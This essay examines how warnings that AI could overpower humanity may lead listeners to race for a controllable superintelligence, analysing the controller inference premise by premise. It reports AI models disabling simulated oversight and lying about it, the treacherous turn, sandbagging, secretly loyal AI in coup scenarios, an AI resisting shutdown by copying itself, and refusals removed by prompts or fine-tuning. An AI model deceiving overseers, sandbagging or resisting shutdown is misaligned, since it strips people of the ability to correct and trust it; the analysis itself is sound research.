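# From AI that could overpower humanity to a controller who could overpower everyone else

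## The warning and what a listener can take from it

Some leading AI researchers and heads of AI companies warn that future systems could kill, overpower or permanently sideline humanity. A catastrophe argument of this kind has to hold that the systems would be extraordinarily powerful, since a weak system with bad aims could do only limited harm. A listener who accepts the point about power can conclude that whoever controls such a system could overpower everyone else, and that it may be worth racing to build it first. In that case, the warning encourages the race that the people giving it fear. Whether a listener reasons this way, and whether the reasoning is any good, depends on what else the listener believes.

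### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Writers differ over how skilled those people must be. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sets the standard at a human expert's level in basically any cognitive task, excluding work that needs a body. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set it at the level of the most competent humans, but only on most tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation in nearly every domain. A few researchers think AGI already exists, but Rendall and colleagues describe superintelligence as still a theoretical possibility.

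An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers, users or society intended. A "goal" here means an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably brings about, whether or not the system has an inner life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways that systems acquire the wrong goals. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers taught an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent walked past it to the old spot.

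Loss of control means that no human can direct, correct or stop a powerful AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, which distinguishes loss of control from the ordinary misbehaviour of present systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it to pursue their own goals. In a takeover, AI systems actively undermine human control until they hold the power that people used to hold.

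People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would be sufficient. An AI that could wreck the institutions through which people govern themselves, but could not govern in their place, would justify the warning but be much less attractive to anyone who hoped to rule with it.

### A catastrophe argument in five steps

Versions of the argument differ in detail, but most of them have roughly this shape:

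1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Such systems could overpower humanity if they tried.
3. Their goals may differ from ours.
4. Once they were ahead, nobody could stop them.
5. The result would be permanent.

Forecasts for the first step have shortened quickly since a 2023 survey, cited by Rendall and colleagues, in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many researchers now expect AGI within a decade. Bengio argues that the move from AGI to superintelligence might then take only months, because one trained system able to match the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, working without rest to build something better. Sceptics reply that even the most brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

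The case for the second step rests largely on comparisons. Bengio points to the European invasions of the Americas, where vastly superior technology led to catastrophe for the weaker side. Rendall and colleagues compare humans trying to control a superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult. These comparisons show that a large enough gap in ability decides a conflict, but not how large the gap between AI and humans would be. Bengio also gives a more concrete mechanism. States rarely use biological weapons in war, mainly because the pathogen could spread back to the attacker, but that risk would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity.

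The third step doesn't require malice, because more power, more resources and a better chance of survival help with almost any goal. Even a system with a mundane objective could have reason to acquire all of them. Bengio explains how the trouble might start. Suppose developers give an AI a main goal G and a safety specification S, written in ordinary language. If the AI can reach G while respecting every sensible reading of S, there is no conflict. If it cannot easily do both, it will search for a reading that satisfies the letter of S but defeats its purpose, much as a corporation's lawyers search a tax code for loopholes, and a superintelligence would be better at this than they are.

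There is some laboratory evidence of the behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models that researchers told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. The report, published in February 2026, judged that no existing system had the range of abilities that loss of control would require. Agents still failed reliably on longer tasks, though the length of task they could handle had been doubling about every seven months. That judgement applied to the systems available at the time. In September, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had been drastically fast since roughly the summer.

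Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not simply switch off a superintelligence, because it would have a strong incentive to stop them. Being off would thwart nearly any aim it had. It could spread copies of itself through the internet, break into critical systems to gain leverage, or talk people into leaving it running. Bargaining offers little protection either, because, as Bengio observes, deals hold when neither party can be confident of defeating the other, and a superintelligence might well be confident of defeating humanity.

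The last step, permanence, does not require extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes situations where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. It predicts that the second kind would last indefinitely, with outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

Experts disagree about nearly all of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the abilities needed or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. The argument can still change what listeners do, even if they accept only part of it.

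### The same power as a prize

The claim that advanced AI could overpower humanity is a claim about ability. What the AI would want and whether anyone could restrain it are separate questions that come later in the argument. A listener who mainly takes in the point about ability learns that somebody is about to build something capable of defeating everyone. A listener who takes in the whole argument learns the same thing if they think that misaligned goals are a problem for careless developers and that their own side is careful.

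The controller of a powerful AI is the person, company or state that directs what the AI does. The controller inference is the step from "this AI could overpower humanity" to "whoever controls this AI could overpower everyone else".

People who warn that AI could overpower humanity often draw this inference themselves, as a second warning, so it should not be attributed to a failure to understand the first. Bengio argues that even if someone learned to control a superintelligence, the world would still lack institutions to stop a government or a corporation from using it to dominate others, and he raises the possibility of an autocratic world government. In his January 2026 essay, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised it, Amodei expresses terror at "AI-enabled authoritarianism" and then names AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk. Rendall and colleagues write that a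 state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy with itself on top, then add that an AI that escaped control might take the top place instead. Each describes a single capability and two parties that might end up wielding it.

An AI could even exploit this inference. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who imagines a superintelligence sending its source code and detailed engineering instructions to foreign governments, "with the promise of helping them attain world domination". The natural recipient would be a government that had already inferred from the AI's danger that whoever controlled it could overpower everyone else.

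One objection is that the power described in the warning may not be the kind that rulers want. A commenter on the online post *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful* distinguished the power to do good, the power to deter harm and the power to do indiscriminate harm. Nuclear weapons deter other nuclear weapons but are good for little else, while an engineered pandemic kills without helping or deterring anyone. The commenter suggested that policy-makers would have less reason to race for superintelligence if they came to see it as closer to the pandemic. The distinction is a good one, but it helps only with some versions of the warning. No sane ruler would want an AI's power to release a plague, but almost any ruler would want its ability to outthink opponents, persuade their citizens and advance technology faster than they can.

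### Information hazards and attention hazards

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which Bostrom calls a data hazard. It can also be a general idea. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs, and sometimes just showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in doing it.

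An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to an already public idea causes harm. Bostrom argues that this can happen because there are countless ways of doing harm, and an adversary has to find the ones that work. If a country's public discussion of defence concentrates on viral attacks, an adversary can infer that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives. The better the defenders are at identifying their worst vulnerability, the more their conclusions help the attacker.

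Warnings about AI fit this pattern fairly well. Nobody needs secret information to conclude that very capable AI would be useful in a struggle for power. But heads of state have many technologies to consider, and when a group of eminent scientists announces that one of them could overpower humanity, it does a good deal to help them decide which to fund. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has described how warnings misfire in much this way.

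The warning fits Bostrom's definition imperfectly, because the definition covers only harm from true information. Suppose that a superintelligence could overpower humanity and that nobody could control it. The warning would then be true, but a listener who raced to build one after hearing it would also be acting on a false belief that it could be controlled. The warning never contained that belief, and it does harm only when the listener already holds it. The pathogen's genetic sequence, by contrast, is dangerous to publish because the instructions it contains work.

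Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding it may infer that it is valuable. He also concedes that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he hopes that on balance they reduce the risk.

People disagree about how much more harm further attention to AI's power could do. In the discussion of *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful*, the founder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more capable AI, agreed that "AI can be very powerful" was an information hazard and that keeping it out of the mainstream would probably have been good. But the founder argued that it was too late, because ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing app in history, billions of dollars were flowing in, and the idea that AI might be disastrous had also gone mainstream.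 Another participant replied that attention comes in degrees and that governments could still pay less of it. The reply is correct on Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard, because drawing attention to an idea can add risk even after the idea is public. The founder's point has grown stronger in practice, since by late 2026 most governments probably knew that AI is powerful without activists telling them.

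What they make of that fact is still unclear, and the signs are mixed. Amodei's September essay lists losing control of AI systems among the serious risks and calls for slower progress, but also argues that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. Bengio chaired the first international report on AI safety, with a panel from thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Its 2026 successor treats loss of control as a risk that policy-makers should prepare for. On 29 September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) proclaimed an "Era of Super Intelligence", using the term as a new official name for AI in general, not in the stricter sense defined above. A voluntary accord with technology companies came the same day. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism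 and self-policing. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) described the accord as a response to concerns about AI, signed by the leaders of six companies. It also reported that President Trump, whose slogan is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", had turned down cooperation with China on safety.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength. The same question applies to all of these actors. Someone who expects to lose control of AI has no reason to want it first, however powerful it is. To conclude from the warning that racing is worthwhile, a listener must therefore also expect the winner to keep control.

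## The inference from a dangerous AI to a powerful controller, premise by premise

An expectation of keeping control is only one of the things a listener needs before the warning becomes a reason to race. Written out in full, the controller inference has five premises:

1. An AI of this kind could overpower humanity, even if people resisted.
2. The same ability would serve any goal, not only the AI's own.
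3. Someone can direct the AI, at full strength, against other people.
4. Everyone else is no harder to overpower than the humanity in the warning.
5. When it is over, the controller still controls the AI.

If all five hold, the controller could overpower everyone else and stay on top afterwards.

Premise 1 comes from the warning itself. Premise 2 comes from a claim that people who give the warning usually also make, to explain how something very intelligent could have terrible aims. The listener has to supply the remaining premises, and many people who give the warning doubt that a person could direct such an AI toward a chosen goal or that it would keep following orders.

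Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) come close to stating the inference outright in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They call the people whose goals an AI is meant to share the "alignment target", and argue that if a misaligned AGI could disempower humanity, an alignment target "with control over an AGI" could presumably turn it on everyone else. The phrase "with control over" builds premise 3 into the description of the alignment target. They also point out that the argument can't rest on concepts alone, because if the alignment target included every being whose interests count morally, nobody would be left outside it to oppress. An AI could then be under human control even though no particular human could turn it on the others.

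### The same three steps, for the AI or for its owner

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute on AI strategy about how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. To explain why the danger deserved attention, they set a bare model of AI takeover beside a bare model of a coup:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
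|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

The models differ only in whom the AI serves. The three researchers add that most of the detailed routes to power appear in both, as do many of the precautions. For example, auditors who search an AI for hidden goals of its own might also find that someone had made it secretly loyal to the chief executive.

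The detailed routes do look alike. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, describes AIs that deceive people into thinking they are safe, spread into important positions and then use them to disempower humanity. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive orders the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successor, and eventually the army buys robots that will obey the executive. A general inspecting those robots would see the same thing if they were instead controlled by the deceptive AIs the paper describes.

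Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* reaches a similar result through a thought experiment. He imagines that a country of 50 million people appears around 2027, all of them much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as anyone else. He asks what this country wants. He then supposes that it simply follows instructions, like a country of mercenaries, and asks what terrorists could do with it, and what a dictator or a rogue company could do if they had built it. He writes that the country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, and he calls the "if it chose to" part the key question. The inference to a powerful controller replaces that condition with "if its controller told it to".

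A controller's order can replace the AI's own motive in the argument, provided that the AI obeys. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capabilities alone don't produce a loss of control, because an AI must also have a propensity to use them against human intentions. But the report also says that someone could design or instruct an AI to undermine human control.

Both models involve an AI able to overpower humanity. They differ in the middle step, which is misalignment in one and control by a small group in the other. If an AI would be powerful and misaligned, that is no evidence that a small group could control it, and if anything it is evidence that they couldn't.

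The models also don't address the gap between seizing one country in a coup and overpowering everyone, which is what the controller inference is about. Forethought connects the two by suggesting that very rapid progress might give the leading country extreme dominance, so whoever had seized it could go on to control the rest of the world. That may be right, but it is a further assumption that isn't in the three steps.

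### Whether the ability serves any goal

The usual defence of premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states it as the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it can have. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent could be superb at all of this and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very unintelligent system that might be unable to hold a complicated goal, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for long.

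One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that some goals are wrong. If there are moral truths that move anyone who fully understands them, perhaps a superintelligence would understand them and refuse to serve a tyrant. Bostrom replies that an agent could reason impeccably about means and still lack whatever faculty it needs to fully grasp those truths. Even if this reply fails, the objection does little for someone who wants to accept the warning about dangerous AI but reject the inference to a powerful controller. If intelligence guaranteed good goals, a superintelligence would refuse to serve dictators, but it also wouldn't want to overpower humanity, so most of the warning would be wrong too.

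The thesis is about which minds are possible. Together with premise 1, it implies that there could be an AI that would make a particular general ruler of the world, but not that the general could build one. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for people who know how to build the intelligence. He also thinks it would be easier to create an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values. A general's wish to rule a living world on their own terms seems much closer to human values than to counting sand.

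The inference has another gap, because even if intelligence can serve any goal, a particular way of defeating humanity may not. If premise 1 is true, there is at least one plan by which the AI could overpower humanity. The inference to a powerful controller also requires that at least one of these plans leave the controller alive with something worth ruling. The warning that AI could overpower humanity could be true even if every such plan would kill the controller or leave them nothing worth ruling.

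An engineered pandemic is the clearest example of a plan that might be in P but not in C, because no sane ruler would want to release one. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson observes that very few people want everyone to die, whereas a great many want more power. He also thinks that full extinction is quite hard to achieve with a bioweapon, especially if defenders have AI too. A controller who hoped to gain power through a pandemic would need much more than the pathogen, such as a secret supply of vaccine for the people they wanted to keep alive, or a threat that governments believed and thought they could end by surrendering.

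Ruling is a different kind of achievement, as the history of coups shows. Davidson describes a case in Ghana where officers seized power, met widespread dissatisfaction and ended up handing the country back to a more democratic government. They had enough force to remove the old government, but they couldn't run the country without everybody else's cooperation. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson also explains that a military coup succeeds mainly by convincing the rest of the armed forces that it has already succeeded. This is why plotters capture radio stations, and why a tenth of an army can sometimes be enough, often without bloodshed. Power of this sort consists largely of what living people expect and are prepared to do, so a weapon that kills them all destroys it.

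A harder case is a plan that works only because the AI does not mind human extinction. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says of an indifferent AI that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Without needing to command anyone, such an AI could take the land, energy and materials that people live on, and people would die as a side effect. Some of the motives that Amodei considers would allow similar plans. For instance, an AI might conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players.

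A controller who wants one country spared gives the same AI a harder problem, because the AI must win while keeping that country's air breathable and its people fed. How much harder depends on the AI's margin of superiority. An AI that could defeat humanity in a hundred ways would still have plenty left after excluding those that kill everybody, but one that could only just win, and only without regard to who survived, would fail under this restriction. Premise 2 is therefore fairly safe when the warning is about an AI vastly superior to people, and much weaker when the warning is about a reckless system with a single devastating method of attack.

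Even an AI that is indifferent to people would have to keep some of them alive and working until machines can run power stations and chip factories by themselves. If it killed everyone before then, it would soon stop running. During that period, its plans would therefore look more like a ruler's.

An AI working with copies of itself could try to take power without any willing human accomplice, and this ability would be at least as useful to a human controller. Forethought notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Loyal AI systems could replace all of these people. With such systems, the officers in Ghana could have ignored the dissatisfaction, and a coup leader could eventually discard even close allies.

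A controller adds one weakness to such a plan, because the police can arrest a person, whereas the AI can run in many places at once. But some controllers also have an advantage that no AI has. Davidson told AXRP that a president can openly demand that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and can make a respectable legal case for it. A company that wanted the same robots to obey its chief executive would have to hide this from every inspector, as would an AI acting for itself.

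### Power to do things and power over people

The word "overpower" covers several things that the philosopher Adam Bales tries to separate in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, from "power-over", the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to through the money the cure brings, and the patients gain some too. Power-over need not harm the people subject to it. A good basketball coach, for example, has power over the team with the team's consent. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, and whenever one party dominates, another loses power.

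Bales uses the distinction to show that the simplest argument for AI takeover shifts from one kind of power to another. The standard reason for expecting AIs to seek power, that it helps with almost any goal, concerns power-to. But the conclusion that humans must therefore lose power would follow directly only from domination. The argument needs a further step to show that humanity would lose power if an AI gained it.

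In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect misaligned AIs to gain power at humanity's expense, because many types of power, such as military power, are zero-sum and because people would use their own power to disable the AIs. Bales agrees that an AI might want power over humans to stop them from threatening it, and adds that it might want their labour. But force is not always the best way to get safety or labour. An attack invites retaliation, and one country often does better by trading with another than by conquering it. An AI that paid people well for their work might leave them freer than before.

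The inference to a powerful controller can also confuse power-to with power-over. Much of what people imagine when they hear that an AI would be extraordinarily powerful is power-to, such as inventions, money and scientific discoveries, whereas a would-be ruler wants power-over. Someone who controlled an AI with enormous power-to might become the richest person in history while everyone else became richer too, and it would be strange to call that overpowering them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that power concentrated in a few organisations does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, even if the AI does exactly what its operators intend. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the organisations' influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

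This is why premise 1 has to mention resistance. An AI that could do astonishing things would give its controller power-to, but not necessarily power over other people. If it could also defeat people who were trying to stop it, it could compel them, at least if it could do so without killing them.

Bales distinguishes three ways in which humans could be worse off for power, and they differ in their value to a controller. Domination is what a would-be ruler wants. Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build flourishing lives, or even to find food and shelter. A controller could do this to others but might gain little from it. Disenfranchisement means humanity as a species loses its influence over where civilisation goes, though people could still live quite comfortably. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there, while AIs build a civilisation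 across the rest of the galaxy in which humans have no say.

On Bales's definition, complete disenfranchisement rules out every kind of human influence, including the whims of a single dictator. A catastrophe argument that ends in complete disenfranchisement therefore ends in a world with no human controller. The listener can't keep that conclusion and replace the AI with a person. They can keep only the claim that AI could overpower humanity, and they have to build a different argument on it.

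The argument about a human controller is stronger in one respect. Bales notes that an AI has reason to rule people only within what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where it is capable enough to have power over them but still has something to gain from their labour or to fear from their anger. A much more capable AI might not bother to rule anyone, but its controller could still want to, because people can want obedience, status or revenge for its own sake, however little use their subjects are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it plausible that many humans would take control over humanity if they could do so securely.

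### The premises that the listener adds

Premise 3 is that someone can direct the AI against other people. This requires slightly more than reliable control of a superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to keep. An AI might do its owner's research and run their factories but still refuse to help with a coup, in which case the owner would be rich but would not hold sovereign power. AI companies already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and Forethought recommends that they also train them to follow the law and to refuse to plant secret loyalties in other systems.

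Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give reasons not to expect too much of refusals. Users can get around them with carefully written prompts, and a tiny amount of further training can remove them entirely. Only some users have the access needed to retrain a model, but its developer always does, as does anyone who steals it. Current refusals would therefore restrain a company's customers much more than its owner, who is the more likely controller.

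Premise 4 does not follow from the warning alone. An AI that could defeat all of humanity could also defeat humanity minus one company or state, particularly with that company or state on its side, if the remaining people were in the same condition as the people in the warning. In the warning, people usually have no comparable AI and often don't realise what is happening until too late. The controller's opponents may be in a quite different condition, above all if they have AI of their own, and so could be harder to defeat even though there are fewer of them.

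Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop someone from using it badly. One answer is that they might have nothing as good, if one group has exclusive access to the best systems. Davidson added that even people with good AI could not just install it on robots that the government controls. These answers are reasonable for a coup, where one government owns the army's hardware, but they do not settle what happens when the other side is a foreign state with its own hardware.

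Premise 5 can fail after everything else has gone to plan. Forethought considers people who attempt a coup with AI systems that, unknown to them, are only pretending to be aligned. According to the report, such a coup might well succeed, until the AI systems seized power themselves. Davidson described the same risk in the interview. A president who knew that the AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of a robot army, but one who wrongly trusted it might stage the coup and make it easier for the AI to take over. The controller would have overpowered everyone else for a while. Outsiders could not easily tell when that period had ended, because a misaligned AI might keep a human figurehead to deal with other countries.

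A controller could lose control of an AI even if it never deceives them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where an AI's goals agree with its controller's now, from dynamic alignment, where they continue to agree as the controller's goals change. Static alignment might be enough for a single devastating attack, but it would be a poor basis for a plan with many steps, let alone for decades of rule. Bostrom argues that almost any agent has a reason to stop others from changing its goals, because it wants to achieve the ones it has now. This makes the problem worse, since the AI might keep pursuing a ruler's original goals after the ruler had changed their mind.

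### A valid conditional and an invalid inference

"Whoever controls this AI could overpower everyone else" can be true even if no one can control it. Similarly, anyone who commanded the tides could flood any port in the world, but navies don't plan for this because no one can command them. The controller inference is valid when read as a conditional whose "if" clause includes premises 3 to 5. If someone could direct such an AI against others, if those others were no harder to beat than humanity as the warning describes it, and if the AI kept obeying, then that person could overpower everyone else and remain dominant. People who warn about both AI takeover and AI-enabled tyranny can reason this way without contradicting themselves.

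A listener who concludes that their own side could rule the world has left out the "if". That conclusion does not follow from the warning and the orthogonality thesis alone, since it could be false in several ways even if the warning is true. The AI might overpower everybody, beginning with the people who built it. The controller might attack and lose to a coalition that also has AI. The controller might win and govern for a year before the AI removes them. Or the AI's only way of beating humanity might be a plague that kills everyone, including the controller.

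Uncertainty about the added premises also accumulates. Suppose a listener grants premises 1 and 2 and gives each of the other three a 70% chance, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. At 90% each it would be about 73%, and at 50% each it would be 12.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, and they don't determine whether a race would be worthwhile, since that also depends on how good winning would be and how bad failure would be. Failure could mean losing to other people, if the controller misjudged the rivals, or causing the catastrophe that the warning described, if the controller misjudged the AI.

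## What control means, and why belief in it decides the sign

A listener who expects to keep control of a powerful AI may be picturing the AI on their own computer, which mostly does as they ask. The controller inference needs much more than this. It needs four grades of control:

1. Ordinary obedience: the AI does what its user asks in everyday work.
2. Hostile effort: it works at full strength on tasks directed against other people.
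3. Obedience during a seizure of power: it keeps following orders when nobody outside can check it.
4. Lasting obedience: it goes on following orders afterwards, and so do the systems that replace it.

Everyday use of AI shows almost only how well it obeys ordinary requests. People ask for software or a summary of a contract, and they often find out fairly soon if the result is wrong. Most mistakes do little harm, there are many to learn from, and the developer can retrain the model before the next release.

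It is harder to confirm that an AI is doing its best on a hostile task. A refusal is visible, but an AI could also accept the task and deliberately do it badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, points out that sandbagging is a greater problem where people can't reliably recognise good performance or have few examples to judge by. Planning a war has both features. A general who asks for a plan to disable a rival's missiles can't launch the attack a thousand times to find out whether the AI held back a better plan.

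For obedience to last, it has to carry over each time the AI is replaced. No ruler would keep the same system for thirty years, and AI systems would probably soon be designing their own successors. Suppose each generation has a 98% chance of passing on its loyalty intact, and nobody can restore that loyalty once it is lost. After twenty generations, the chance that the ruler still has loyal systems is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

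### The treacherous turn

An AI's good behaviour today may not predict good behaviour later, as Bostrom explains in *Superintelligence* (2014). While an AI with aims of its own is weak, it does best by cooperating, because people who catch it misbehaving will retrain it or switch it off. It therefore behaves much like a loyal AI. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer has that reason to cooperate, and it acts on its own aims without warning. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

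Good behaviour can be weak evidence that an AI is loyal. Suppose a developer is 70% confident of an AI's loyalty before a safety test. A loyal AI would pass the test 99% of the time, and a disloyal one that was good at pretending would pass it 95% of the time. If the AI passes, the developer's confidence should rise only to about 71%.

Bostrom also describes a version that involves no deceit. An AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by being useful. Later it becomes clever enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which serves the goal much better. The sponsor is the controller in the controller inference. Until it implanted the electrodes, the AI would have had a spotless and honest record.

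The danger of a treacherous turn is easy to overstate. AI systems are unlikely to become flawless liars overnight, and the first ones to try may well get caught. If a disloyal AI would pass the test only half the time, a pass should raise the developer's confidence that its AI is loyal from 70% to about 82%, which is a useful gain. The value of the test therefore depends heavily on how well AI systems can hide disloyalty.

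The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine its oversight without being noticed. Much of Anthropic's case depends on this claim, because a lack of observed sabotage is reassuring only if the company would have noticed sabotage. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

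### Trusting the AI when nobody else can check it

Someone who uses AI to seize power gives it an unusually good opportunity for a treacherous turn, in which it stops cooperating and acts against them. In an online comment, Finnveden argued that such a person has to trust the AI to seize power for them, and can't easily use people to control it in the meantime, because most people oppose the plan. An ordinary company that suspects its model of misbehaving can ask its engineers to investigate, bring in outside auditors or call the police. A coup leader who did any of this would risk exposing the coup.

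Finnveden then argued that if the AI had every chance to keep power for itself but handed it to the coup leader instead, efforts to align it were probably going well. Another commenter objected that the AI might only be using the coup leader temporarily, and Finnveden more or less accepted this. Even if the inference is right, it can't help the leader decide whether to stage a coup, since the evidence would only come from staging one.

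Machiavelli described the problem in Amodei's image of a country of mercenaries, but with human ones. In chapter 12 of *The Prince*, he argues that a hired captain who lacks ability will ruin his employer by losing the war. An able captain can't be trusted, because he will pursue his own greatness by turning on his employer or attacking people the employer wanted left alone. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians at Caravaggio, then joined them against Milan and became its duke.

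John Hawkwood, an English captain who served Florence, never seized the city, but Machiavelli gives him little credit for it. Machiavelli argues that nobody could tell whether Hawkwood was loyal because he had not conquered, and that if he had, the Florentines would have been at his mercy. Much the same is true of an AI that has never been in a position to take over.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. Mercenary captains arrived with their ambitions already formed, whereas developers have some influence over what an AI pursues, and an AI could in principle be both able and loyal. The comparison is too optimistic in another respect, because a controller who began to doubt a superintelligence might be unable to get rid of it. The Venetians were able to execute their captain Carmagnola when they began to doubt him and could neither use him nor safely dismiss him.

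### Why belief in control decides the sign

Nobody deciding whether to build such an AI can be certain it would obey, so they have to act on a probability. Believed controllability is the probability an actor assigns to being able to direct the AI it builds, which may differ from the true probability. A small calculation shows how believed controllability combines with belief in the AI's power.

Suppose that a single actor, with no rivals, is considering whether to try to build an AI that could overpower everyone. Let p be the chance, in the actor's opinion, that such an AI is attainable. Let c be believed controllability, which here has to cover all four grades. If the AI turns out to be unattainable, the actor gains and loses nothing. If the actor builds it and controls it, the prize is worth 1. If the actor builds it and fails to control it, the loss is 5. The expected value of trying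 is then

p × (c − 5(1 − c)),

which simplifies to p × (6c − 5). Four cases show how it behaves:

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.9 | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| c = 0.7 | −0.08 | −0.48 |

Suppose a warning convinces the actor that such an AI is much more likely than they thought, raising p from 0.1 to 0.6, and changes nothing else. An actor who is 90% confident of control becomes six times as keen to build it, while one who is 70% confident becomes six times as reluctant. Raising p increases the size of the expected value but can't change its sign, which is positive only when the actor's confidence in control, c, is above 5/6, or about 83%.

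Someone who warns about AI takeover usually hopes to raise p, by arguing that the AI would be powerful, and to lower c, by arguing that nobody could control it. For a listener who is confident of control, raising p makes building the AI more attractive, while lowering c makes it less so. For example, an actor might start with p = 0.1 and c = 0.9. If the warning raises p to 0.6, c must fall to about 0.84 for the actor to be no more eager to build the AI than before. If c falls only to 0.87, the actor is more eager than before, despite having accepted a good part of the warning about control.

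The loss of 5 is only an example. If the loss is L times the prize, the sign changes at c = L/(1 + L). Someone who thinks the loss would be 99 times as large as the prize needs to be more than 99% confident of control. A dictator who expects to be overthrown next year has much less to lose, and if the loss is only half the prize, a one-in-three chance of control is enough. Two people can therefore agree about p and c and still reach opposite decisions. The threshold also changes when there is a rival, because declining to build the AI no longer guarantees that nobody else will.

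An actor who is 95% confident of each grade of control, assuming the previous ones hold, is only about 81% confident of all four together, which is below the threshold. This calculation overstates the risk a little, because not every failure would be a disaster. If the AI simply refused to attack anyone, its owner would miss out on the prize but wouldn't suffer a loss five times as large. If failures of ordinary obedience and hostile effort cause no loss beyond the missed prize, the expected value becomes positive again, at roughly 0.37 × p. The actor's decision then depends on obedience during and after the seizure of power, the two grades that nobody has been able to observe.

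### Strong enough to win, too weak to escape

The calculation treats the AI as having one fixed level of ability, but real AI systems improve over time. An actor could therefore hold an intermediate belief, that AI will be strong enough to beat rivals before it is strong enough to escape. That actor can agree that nobody could control a superintelligence and still want to race, planning to use the AI to defeat their rivals before it can escape, and then stop. This belief is attractive because it lets people accept nearly the whole warning and still treat the AI as a prize.

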